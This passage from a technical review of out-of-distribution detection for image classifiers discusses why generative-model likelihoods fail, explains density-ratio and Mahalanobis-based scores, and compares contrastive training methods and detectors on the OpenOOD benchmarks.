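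A model trained on clothing photographs also gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing, and two other kinds of generative model showed the same failure. Averaging five separately trained Glow models didn't help, and stopping training early wouldn't either, because the gap was there throughout training. The failure occurs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher density.

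### Simple images get high densities

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the gap by comparing the pixel statistics of the two datasets. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have roughly the same average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. They approximate the log density by a quadratic curve around the shared mean. For a version of Glow whose stretching term is the same for every image, the average log density of house numbers then exceeds that of CIFAR-10 by about

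$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right).$$

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels, summed over the image. The $\alpha$ terms depend on the network's weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian. Squares can't be negative, so no choice of weights reverses the sign. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicts that reducing an image's variance by moving all its pixels towards grey raises its density.

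Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, describe the same pattern in terms of image complexity, which they measured by file size after lossless compression, as in the PNG format. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log density across a dozen datasets was below $-0.9$. They also averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, which makes the images simpler without giving them any content. The density rose at every step. A compressor that has never seen the training data would thus be about as accurate as the generative model at detecting outliers.

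### The densest point is not a typical one

Another explanation relies on the geometry of high-dimensional space. Suppose each of 3,072 coordinates is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian. The density is highest at the centre, where every coordinate is zero, but samples almost never land near it. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared numbers that average 1, so the distance is about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ and almost always between 53 and 58. The centre has $e^{1536}$ times the density of a point at that distance, but the thin shell has so much more volume that it holds nearly all the probability. Statisticians call the set of ordinary samples the *typical set*.

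Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that house numbers resemble the centre of this Gaussian. The CIFAR-10 model gives them high densities but never generates anything like them. A detector should then reject inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Their test takes a batch of $M$ images and rejects it if

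$$\left| \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H \right| > \varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images. They set $\varepsilon$ by drawing many batches from held-out ID images.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches, against 1% of ID batches. It needs batches because the densities of single ID and OOD images overlap too much, which is a serious restriction for a system that must judge each input as it arrives. It also fails on near OOD images, flagging only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even when each contained 150 images. This is probably because the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have similar colours, contrast and detail, and so similar densities. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the failure to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets have different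 classes.

The Gaussian is only an analogy for what these models do. A test that measured how far Glow's latent vectors lay from the Gaussian shell flagged only 19% of the ten-image batches of house numbers as out-of-distribution.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the true density would not be enough to solve the problem, because its ranking of inputs depends on how the inputs are represented. The explanations so far, by contrast, leave open whether a better model would solve it.

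Suppose a density-based detector looks for unusual skin spots using only their width, $w$. Spots 1 mm wide have a density of 0.2 per millimetre and spots 4 mm wide have a density of 0.4, so the wide spots look more ordinary. Now suppose the detector uses $w^2$ instead, which contains the same information. Squaring stretches the scale by a factor of $2w$, so the density of $w^2$ is the density of $w$ divided by $2w$. The narrow spots now have a density of $0.2/2 = 0.1$ and the wide spots $0.4/8 = 0.05$, so the narrow spots look more ordinary, although the spots and their frequencies have not changed.

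Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, a reversible change of coordinates can make the density equal to that score everywhere. The ranking of inputs by density therefore depends on the coordinates, as do tests based on typical sets. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal input and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

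Pixels were not chosen to help a detector, even if nobody picks coordinates to mislead one. They reflect decisions about cameras, colour processing and file formats, and Le Lan and Dinh point out that these have little to do with what makes an image abnormal. Their proof shows that density cannot guarantee detection, but not that it must fail in any particular coordinates. The proof also covers learned features, including those that hold only relevant information. Contrastive training is one way of choosing coordinates, and only experiments can show whether the choice is good.

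### Dividing by a background density

A ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a second, background distribution gives the narrow spots a density of 0.1 per millimetre and the wide ones 0.8. The ratios are $0.2/0.1 = 2$ and $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. Switching to squared width divides both densities at each width by the same factor, so the ratios stay at 2 and 0.5. However, someone has to choose the background distribution, which amounts to a guess about what outliers look like.

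Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, arrived at this score from a practical problem. They wanted to recognise DNA from unknown bacteria, and found that the density of a sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which says little about the species. For pictures of clothing, it depended on the number of black background pixels. They train two generative models and use

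$$s(x) = \log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

The model $p$ is trained on the original training data, and the background model $p_0$ on copies in which typically 10% to 20% of the letters or pixel values are replaced at random. The replacements destroy meaningful patterns but keep overall statistics such as the amount of black. If both models capture those statistics equally well, the statistics cancel in the ratio. The table gives AUROCs for the better of two versions of the background model.

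| Training data | Outliers | Density | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9.5% | 93.1% |
| Ten classes of bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 62.6% | 75.5% |

The gain is smallest for bacteria, whose new classes lie among the known ones in the family tree. Still, the score of 75.5% was higher than that of any classifier-based detector in the comparison. The best of these, a version of ODIN adapted to DNA sequences, reached 69.7%. Ren and colleagues tuned the background model on other outliers, such as grey versions of the CIFAR-10 images, though they show that simulated outliers can be used to choose the replacement rate.

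Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor as the background, which requires no second model and no tuning. With its sign reversed so that high means in-distribution, their score is the compressed size in bits per dimension minus the model's bits per dimension. If a photograph takes 5.5 bits under the compressor and 3.5 under the model, it scores 2.0. An image of a house number that takes 3.0 and 2.4 scores only 0.6, because it is simple enough for almost any compressor to encode in few bits.

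With Glow, the method of Serrà and colleagues raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 8.3% to 95.0%. Against CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 58.2% to 73.6% with Glow, but only from 52.6% to 53.5% with PixelCNN++, another generative model. Even the 73.6% is probably too high. Serrà and colleagues took their in-distribution scores from the training images, and CIFAR-10's own test images already reach 61.8% when treated as outliers in the same way. Part of the result therefore comes from the images being new to the model, regardless of their content.

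Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. A detector can use one to score a test image without computing a density. It adds noise to the image, lets the model restore it, and measures how far the result is from the original. A model trained on animals and vehicles should restore a house number badly. This score has weaknesses related to those of density scores. A simple image may be easy to restore whatever it shows, and the detector's designer still has to choose how to measure the difference between two images.

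### Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance

In feature space, density estimation can use much simpler models than Glow. The standard detector is that of Lee and colleagues, which fits a Gaussian to the features of each class but gives all of them the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With $\mu_k$ for the mean of class $k$, $y_i$ for the class of training image $i$ and $N$ for the number of training images,

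$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \mu_{y_i})(z_i - \mu_{y_i})^\top, \qquad s_{\text{MD}}(x) = -\min_k \, (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k).$$

The matrix describes how images vary around the mean of their own class, averaged over all classes.

*Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out Lee and colleagues' weighted sum over several layers, citing evidence that tuning a detector on known outliers biases it towards them.

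Rotating the features, or stretching them along any direction, leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged because the covariance matrix changes to match. Nonlinear changes can alter it. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the detector's performance on ImageNet varied greatly between networks, and links this to large differences in the length of the feature vectors, which violate the Gaussian assumption. Scaling the vectors to length 1 improved the detector consistently across 44 networks.

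### Subtracting the background in feature space

Mahalanobis distance tends to do well on far OOD images and poorly on near OOD ones. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) investigates why by splitting the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, outliers lay clearly farther out than ID images in the 120 directions where the features varied most, but the two looked alike in all the remaining directions.

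The uninformative directions make outliers harder to detect because the squared distance sums the contributions of all directions. For an ID image, each direction contributes about 1, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If an outlier adds 20 in a few informative directions, the increase stands out against ten uninformative directions, whose total has a standard deviation of about 4.5. With 500 uninformative directions, the standard deviation is about 32, and the same increase is easy to miss.

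Their remedy is the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, which applies the density ratio to features. It fits one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the classes, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. It then subtracts the distance under that Gaussian:

$$s_{\text{RMD}}(x) = -\min_k \left[ (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k) - (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z-\mu_0) \right].$$

In a direction where the classes all have the same mean, the class Gaussians and the background Gaussian agree, so the two terms cancel.

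Suppose the features have two dimensions and there are two equally common classes, with means at $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1. The whole training set has a mean of $(0, 0)$, with a variance of $1 + 9 = 10$ in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The table gives both scores for three points.

| Point | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to background | Plain score | Relative score |
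|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (3, 2.5) | 6.25 | 0.9 + 6.25 = 7.15 | −6.25 | 0.9 |
| B, at (1, 0) | 4 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 | −4 | −3.9 |
| C, at (3, 10) | 100 | 0.9 + 100 = 100.9 | −100 | 0.9 |

If the classes are Gaussian, thresholds of about −6.0 for the plain score and about −2.9 for the relative score each accept 95% of ID images. The plain score then rejects A and accepts B, while the relative score does the opposite. A is exactly where its class should be on the coordinate that separates the classes and is unusual only on the other coordinate. B lies between the classes, as a near OOD image might.

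Because of the subtraction, the relative score can miss an outlier that differs from the training data in a way unrelated to the classes, however far away it is. Point C is ten standard deviations from everything in the training set, but only on the second coordinate, which doesn't affect the relative score. Ren and colleagues tested only near OOD data, so their results don't show how often this happens.

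The AUROCs below are for networks trained from scratch.

| Training data and outliers | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Bacterial DNA | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

The relative distance clearly improves on the plain one, but on images it beats softmax probability by less than a point. The plain distance can also be unstable during training. On the DNA network, its AUROC fell from 66.2% partway through training to 53.1% at the end, while the classifier's accuracy on test sequences rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance's AUROC rose along with accuracy.

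The subtraction doesn't always help. On a large vision transformer pretrained on other images and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 94.4% against CIFAR-10, while the relative distance reached 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions, which leaves little to subtract.

Ren and colleagues' analysis also seems to contradict that of Sehwag and colleagues, who found the directions of greatest variance least useful for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. But Ren and colleagues studied features from a classifier, which vary mainly between classes, while Sehwag and colleagues' method, SSD, uses contrastive features learned without labels, which vary in whatever ways distinguish one image from another. No single rule about which directions are useful for detection is likely to hold for both.

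### Training and scoring as separate choices

Most contrastive detectors end with this kind of score. Winkens and colleagues use one Gaussian per class, SSD uses a single Gaussian, and several later methods use the distance to the nearest neighbours. These detectors are also density-based, or nearly so, and differ from the pixel models mainly in the space where they measure density. The table lists AUROCs from several papers for detectors trained on CIFAR-10.

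| Space | Score | Against SVHN | Against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Glow density | 8.3% | 58.2% |
| Pixels | Glow density, corrected by a compressor | 95.0% | 73.6% |
| Ordinary classifier's features | Mahalanobis, shared covariance | – | 88.5% |
| Contrastive features, no labels | Mahalanobis, single Gaussian (SSD) | 99.6% | 90.6% |
| Joint training features | One Gaussian per class | 99.5% | 92.9% |

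The networks differ in size and training, so gaps of a few points mean little. The large gap, on CIFAR-100, is between detectors that use pixels and detectors that use features of any kind. Features from an ordinary classifier close most of it, so contrastive training isn't necessary for that much of the improvement if labels are available. More impressively, SSD closes at least as much of the gap without labels.

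Training and scoring are separate choices, so one can combine them freely. Feng and colleagues, for instance, call their optimal-transport score "training-agnostic" and apply it to contrastive features learned with or without labels. An experiment that varies both can show which training methods suit which scores.

### Three kinds of training, two scores

Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, ran such an experiment. They trained a ResNet-50 in three ways, each for 300 epochs in batches of 256:

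- with class labels and the ordinary classification loss;
- with the supervised contrastive loss;
- with MoCo, or momentum contrast, which uses no labels and tells individual images apart, like SimCLR.

MoCo gets its negatives from a queue of 4,096 recently processed views instead of a very large batch. A second encoder produces the vectors in the queue. Its weights are a moving average of the first encoder's and move 0.1% of the way toward them at each step, so vectors in the queue stay comparable with new ones.

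One of the two scores is the Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance for each class, which uses labels. The features have only 128 dimensions, so even CIFAR-100's 500 images per class are enough to invert the matrix. The other score, *kernel density estimation*, ignores labels. It places a small bump on every training vector $z_i$ and adds up their heights at the new vector $z$. With Gaussian bumps of width $h$,

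$$s_{\text{KDE}}(x) = \log \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\!\left( -\frac{\lVert z - z_i \rVert^2}{2h^2} \right).$$

They classified several pairs of datasets as near or far using the confusion log probability of Winkens and colleagues, computed for each ID class, and set the threshold by hand at −6.5. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is near, and CIFAR-100 against SVHN is far. The values for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 fall on both sides of the threshold. They treat CIFAR-10 against SVHN as far, although its values also fall on both sides by a small margin. The AUROCs are averages over eight runs.

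| Training data and outliers | Score | Ordinary | MoCo | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Kernel density | 95.0% | 57.4% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Mahalanobis | 89.1% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | Kernel density | 85.3% | 56.7% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | Mahalanobis | 85.8% | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Kernel density | 88.3% | 57.6% | 88.2% |
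| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 87.5% | 78.4% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Kernel density | 72.6% | 56.9% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 73.1% | 61.4% | 74.6% |

The choice of detection score matters far more for MoCo than for the ordinary classifier or supervised contrastive training. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, replacing kernel density with the Mahalanobis distance raised MoCo's AUROC by 33 points and lowered the ordinary classifier's by 6. Across all 16 dataset pairs in the study, MoCo beat the ordinary classifier on none with kernel density and on nine with the Mahalanobis distance, while supervised contrastive training beat it on five and fourteen, respectively. Results from kernel density alone would therefore suggest that contrastive training makes detection worse.

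Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that instance-level training can compete with supervised training on far OOD data but not on near OOD data. Their near-OOD results clearly support this, with MoCo 9 to 13 points behind supervised training on the two CIFAR pairs, but the claim about far OOD data has exceptions. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and handwritten digits as outliers, MoCo's AUROC under the Mahalanobis distance was 39.8%, worse than chance. The supervised networks also did poorly, with 65.6% for the ordinary classifier and 62.5% for the contrastive one. Digits are about as far from CIFAR-100's photographs as house numbers are, so distance alone doesn't make an outlier easy to detect.

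### Classes that attract outliers

To explain MoCo's poor performance on near OOD images, Keshtmand and colleagues measured how distinct each class was in feature space. They fitted one Gaussian to the class and another to the whole training set, then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Outliers tended to end up in the least distinct classes, those with the lowest divergence. Keshtmand and colleagues see a parallel with the pixel models, which also favour inputs that match the general statistics of the data.

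MoCo's classes were much less distinct than those of supervised contrastive training. The divergence summed over the classes was 44 for MoCo and 194 for supervised contrastive training on CIFAR-10, and 97 and 1,604 on CIFAR-100. When classes overlap this much, a new kind of animal can resemble the dataset in general without resembling any one class, and fitting a Gaussian to each class will hardly help detect it. House numbers can still be detected because their general statistics differ too. The relative Mahalanobis distance would probably not help MoCo here, since the class Gaussians and the background Gaussian are so similar that subtracting one distance from the other leaves little.

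### How the spread of variance affects each score

Keshtmand and colleagues also measured how evenly the features spread across directions. They computed the singular values of the training features, which measure the spread along each direction, and scaled them to add up to 1. The *spectral decay* is the divergence of these values from an even split. With four directions, an even split gives 0, and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43. A low value means that the features vary substantially in many directions.

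MoCo had the lowest value on every dataset, as expected of a network trained to distinguish every image from every other. Supervised contrastive features also had lower values than the ordinary classifier's features, except on CIFAR-100. Keshtmand and colleagues argue that this variety worsens detection with kernel density and improves it with the Mahalanobis distance.

Kernel density estimation uses plain Euclidean distances, so every direction in which ID features vary adds to the distance between ID images. If the features vary independently in five directions, each with a standard deviation of 1, two ID images are typically about 3.2 apart. An outlier that varies in the same way but is also shifted by 3 in a sixth direction is about 4.4 from an ID image. With 50 directions instead of five, the two distances are 10 and 10.4. Distances between ID images vary by about 1, so the shift is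 hard to detect. The Mahalanobis distance can still detect it if ID images barely vary in the shifted direction. If their standard deviation there is 0.3, the shift adds $(3/0.3)^2 = 100$ to the squared distance, while the total contribution of the other 50 directions varies by only about 10.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is a comparison over five training sets, and feature variety alone doesn't predict detection performance. MoCo's features have the most variety but do worst on near-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive features have less variety than the ordinary classifier's, yet with the Mahalanobis distance they do better on three of the five outlier sets.

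The experiment also doesn't show whether rescaling or labels help MoCo, because the Mahalanobis distance rescales the feature directions and uses class labels, whereas kernel density does neither. Keshtmand and colleagues stress the labels. SSD suggests that rescaling matters more, at least on CIFAR-10, because a single Gaussian without labels reached 90.6% against CIFAR-100, compared with 78.4% for MoCo with labelled Gaussians. However, these results come from different kinds of features. SSD scores the encoder's 2,048 features, while Keshtmand and colleagues score the 128 numbers on which the contrastive loss acts, where the loss most strongly favours spreading images evenly and discarding whatever the random alterations change. Fitting a single Gaussian to their MoCo features would show how much the labels contribute.

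## What benchmarks show about reliability

Most results so far come from papers that introduce a new detector, each with its own choice of networks, outliers and settings. Zhang and colleagues charted the test setups of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. They built OpenOOD v1.5 to let researchers compare detectors under one set of rules, and used it to test about 40 methods. CIDER, the contrastive detector with the most complete results, beat softmax probability on far OOD images for all four training sets, but on near OOD images only for CIFAR-10.

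### The OpenOOD test sets

| Training data (ID) | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, SVHN, textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, SVHN, textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

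ImageNet-1K is the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a subset that takes less computation. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 other classes in a larger version of ImageNet. NINCO has only 5,879 images, but its makers checked them by hand. The near-OOD result is the unweighted average of the AUROCs on SSB-hard and NINCO, so both datasets count equally.

Each near-OOD group includes a set from the same source as the training data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, both come from the Tiny Images collection, so a detector can't separate them by camera or file processing. For a similar reason, Zhang and colleagues leave out the resized versions of two datasets that many older papers used. Resizing left visible artefacts that made the images trivial to detect, whatever they showed.

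### Tuning without the test outliers

Many detectors have settings that someone must choose, such as the number of neighbours $k$ or the cap in ReAct. ODIN and Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector were tuned on images from the test outliers, which makes their results look better than a user could expect. OpenOOD provides separate validation images, including outliers from classes that don't appear among the test outliers. These validation outliers are 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR benchmarks, and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for ImageNet.

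Outliers used in training must also share no classes with the test outliers. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both sets, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

For CIFAR, the validation outliers and one of the near OOD test sets both come from Tiny ImageNet. Although their classes are separate, a setting that happens to suit Tiny ImageNet's image quality will look better than it would on outliers from elsewhere. A shared source can make a large difference. After training on outliers from other ImageNet classes, outlier exposure reached 88.3% on near OOD images for CIFAR-100, eight points above softmax probability. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between those outliers and Tiny ImageNet. On far OOD images, outlier exposure reached 81.4%, and several methods that used no outliers did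 better.

### Contrastive detectors on near OOD images

Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors with contrastive training: CSI, CIDER and NPOS, a relative of CIDER that also generates artificial outliers from the features of ID images. They didn't test SSD or the joint training of Winkens and colleagues, and their paper appeared before PALM, APEX and PID, so it provides no independent check on the claims for those five methods.

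The table gives near-OOD AUROCs. The networks trained on ImageNet-1K are ResNet-50s, and the rest are ResNet-18s. Results for the three smaller datasets are averages over three training runs.

| Training and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax probability | 88.0% | 80.3% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Ordinary, energy | 87.6% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 75.9% |
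| CIDER | 90.7% | 73.1% | 80.6% | 69.0% |
| NPOS | 89.8% | 78.4% | 79.4% | – |

CIDER is about 3 points ahead of softmax probability on CIFAR-10, but about 7 points behind on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. CSI reached 89.5% on CIFAR-10, but Zhang and colleagues didn't have the computing power to run it or NPOS on ImageNet-1K.

The comparison with softmax probability mixes the effects of training and scoring, because CIDER scores an image by its distance to the nearest training features. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a nearest-neighbour score reached 90.6%, almost the same as CIDER. On ImageNet-1K, switching an ordinary network from softmax probability to the nearest-neighbour score lowered the AUROC from 76.0% to 71.1%, and CIDER was another 2 points lower. So the nearest-neighbour score accounts for nearly all of CIDER's gain on CIFAR-10 and most of its deficit on ImageNet-1K.

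### Contrastive detectors on far OOD images

| Training and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax probability | 90.7% | 77.8% | 90.1% | 85.2% |
| Ordinary, energy | 91.2% | 79.8% | 90.9% | 89.5% |
| Ordinary, nearest neighbour | 93.0% | 82.4% | 93.2% | 90.2% |
| CIDER | 94.7% | 80.5% | 90.7% | 92.2% |

CIDER beats softmax probability on every dataset, although its lead on ImageNet-200 is smaller than the variation between training runs. It is about 2 points better than an ordinary network with a nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, and about 2 points worse on the other two datasets. NPOS does better than both on ImageNet-200, with 94.5%.

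On CIFAR-100, CIDER's far OOD AUROC is only 2.7 points above that of softmax probability here, compared with 12.6 points in Peng, Yu and colleagues' comparison. Peng and colleagues used a larger network and different outliers, including the LSUN scenes, on which CIDER had done especially well. A method's lead can therefore depend heavily on which far OOD images researchers choose, even when none of them resemble the training classes.

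CSI did poorly on CIFAR-100, with a far OOD AUROC of 66.3%. Its classification accuracy was only 61.6%, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary network, so its features may have been poor in general. The ImageNet-1K results may also understate what contrastive training can do. Zhang and colleagues used published networks where they could and otherwise fine-tuned an ordinary network for 30 epochs, which is much shorter than full contrastive training.

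### Cheaper ways to improve training

On CIFAR-10, rotation prediction (92.7%) and logit normalisation (92.3%) had the best near-OOD results among methods that used no outliers, and both beat all three contrastive detectors. On ImageNet-1K, post-hoc detectors on ordinary networks did best. ASH reached 78.2% on near-OOD images and 95.7% on far-OOD images, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 75.3% and 78.5%, well below softmax probability. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was consistently best.

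Randomly altering training images can improve OOD detection without a contrastive loss. *AugMix* blends several altered copies of an image and trains the classifier to give the blend the original label. On ImageNet-1K, it raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC by 4 points to 82.2%, the highest in Zhang and colleagues' tests. They suggest that varied training images make a network less likely to rely on incidental features that outliers might share.

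Near-OOD detection improved more slowly than far-OOD detection across the methods tested. Near-OOD images are harder to detect, and they had also been studied less, since most earlier papers used far-OOD outlier sets.

### Familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions

The standard benchmarks take their ID test images from the same source as the training images. Zhang and colleagues also ran a *full-spectrum* test, which adds three kinds of ImageNet variants to the ID test set: corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and new photographs collected by repeating the original process. All show known classes, so a detector should accept them.

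Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors. For softmax probability, it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The best combination tested, AugMix with SHE (a detector that compares features with stored class patterns), reached 69.7%.

Rejecting these images can sometimes help the user. The ordinary classifier was only 54% accurate on the wider ID set, so a detector that rejected the images the classifier got wrong would prevent many wrong labels. The benchmark would still count those rejections as errors, because its scoring depends only on whether the class was in the training data.

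### Four training losses compared

*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) uses OpenOOD to compare cross-entropy with three other losses that use labels. The comparison covers five training runs of a ResNet-18 for each loss on each of three datasets.

- The *prototype loss* draws each image towards a vector for its class and classifies new images by the nearest one.
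- The *average-precision loss* ranks the images of a batch separately for each class and penalises the network when images from other classes rank above those that belong.
- The *triplet loss* compares three images at a time: an anchor, a positive from the same class and a negative from another class.

The triplet loss is the closest of these to contrastive training. If $d_p$ and $d_n$ are the squared distances from the anchor to the positive and the negative, the loss is

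$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max(0,\; d_p - d_n + m).$$

It reaches zero once the negative is farther away than the positive by at least the margin $m$, which Genç and colleagues set to 1. A contrastive loss with one positive and one negative has a similar form. With cosine similarities $s_p$ and $s_n$, it simplifies to

$$L_{\text{con}} = \log\!\left(1 + e^{(s_n - s_p)/\tau}\right).$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2s$, so the triplet loss becomes $\max(0, 2(s_n - s_p) + 1)$. Both losses then depend only on the gap between the two similarities. If $s_p$ is 0.9 and $s_n$ is 0.3, the triplet loss is zero and the network learns nothing more from these three images, while the contrastive loss at a temperature of 0.5 is still 0.26. The larger difference in practice is that a contrastive loss uses more negatives, because it compares each image with a whole batch at once.

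Genç and colleagues did not test any contrastive losses in the strict sense. They excluded losses that need special alterations, large batches or extra regularisation, so their results provide little direct evidence about SimCLR or the supervised contrastive loss.

| Training data | Loss | ID accuracy | Near OOD AUROC | Far OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.0% | 88.2% | 91.0% |
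| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | 95.1% | 87.9% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.6% | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average precision | 94.9% | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.1% | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.2% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.0% | 77.0% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average precision | 77.2% | 79.3% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.7% | 83.5% | 91.2% |
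| ImageNet-200 | Prototype | 86.1% | 80.8% | 89.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.1% | 74.4% | 84.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | Average precision | 86.7% | 82.5% | 90.5% |

Cross-entropy was the most consistent loss. With CIFAR-10, it came third on near out-of-distribution (OOD) images and last on far ones, but trailed by less than 1.5 points. It led or nearly led everywhere else. The triplet loss was slightly ahead of cross-entropy on CIFAR-10's near OOD images but 9 points behind it on ImageNet-200's.

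CIDER shows a similar pattern, with good results with ten classes and worse near-OOD results with more. But the triplet network also classified ImageNet-200 much less accurately than the others, a problem that supervised contrastive training does not normally cause. Genç and colleagues suspect that useful triplets are hard to find among many varied classes. A loss that uses hundreds of negatives at once should be less affected by this.

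The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, as Genç and colleagues acknowledge. They scored the triplet networks by distance to the nearest training image and the others by softmax probability or *entropy*, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. Suppose two images both have a highest class probability of 0.5. For the first image, one other class has the remaining 0.5, and for the second, 50 other classes have 0.01 each. Softmax probability gives both images the same score, but their entropies are 0.69 and 2.65, so a detector based on entropy rates the second as less familiar.

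On CIFAR-100, a network trained with cross-entropy reached 80.5% on far OOD images with this score, the same as CIDER in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Softmax probability reached 77.8% in those tests. The two studies trained their networks separately, but a small change to the score may improve detection of these images as much as CIDER's whole training method does.

### Matching the detector to the network

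Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks to measure how far such results carry over from one network to another. They used OpenOOD's five ImageNet outlier sets, plus handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and a collection of synthetic images. They then split the variance of the AUROCs into parts due to the network, the detector, the type of OOD data and their interactions.

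| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Type of OOD data | 34.2% |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.1% |
| Network alone | 9.7% |
| Combination of all three | 8.7% |
| Detector alone | 7.1% |
| Pairing of detector and OOD type | 5.3% |
| Pairing of network and OOD type | 3.4% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

A pairing effect is the part of a result that the average performance of the network and the detector doesn't explain. Suppose detector A reaches 90% on network 1 and 80% on network 2, while detector B does the reverse. Both detectors and both networks average 85%, so the 10-point variation in results comes entirely from the pairing.

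Krumpl and colleagues found that the pairing of detector and network mattered three times as much as the detector alone, so a detector's average rank is a weak guide to how well it will work on a particular network. The pairing's share rose to about a third when they left out the near-OOD sets. All detectors struggle with near-OOD images, which hides some of the differences between them.

These percentages depend on which datasets and networks the study included. Handwritten digits and hard near-OOD photographs differ greatly in difficulty, which makes the type of data look important. The networks also include 15 from the adversarial training group, some of which are much less accurate than the rest.

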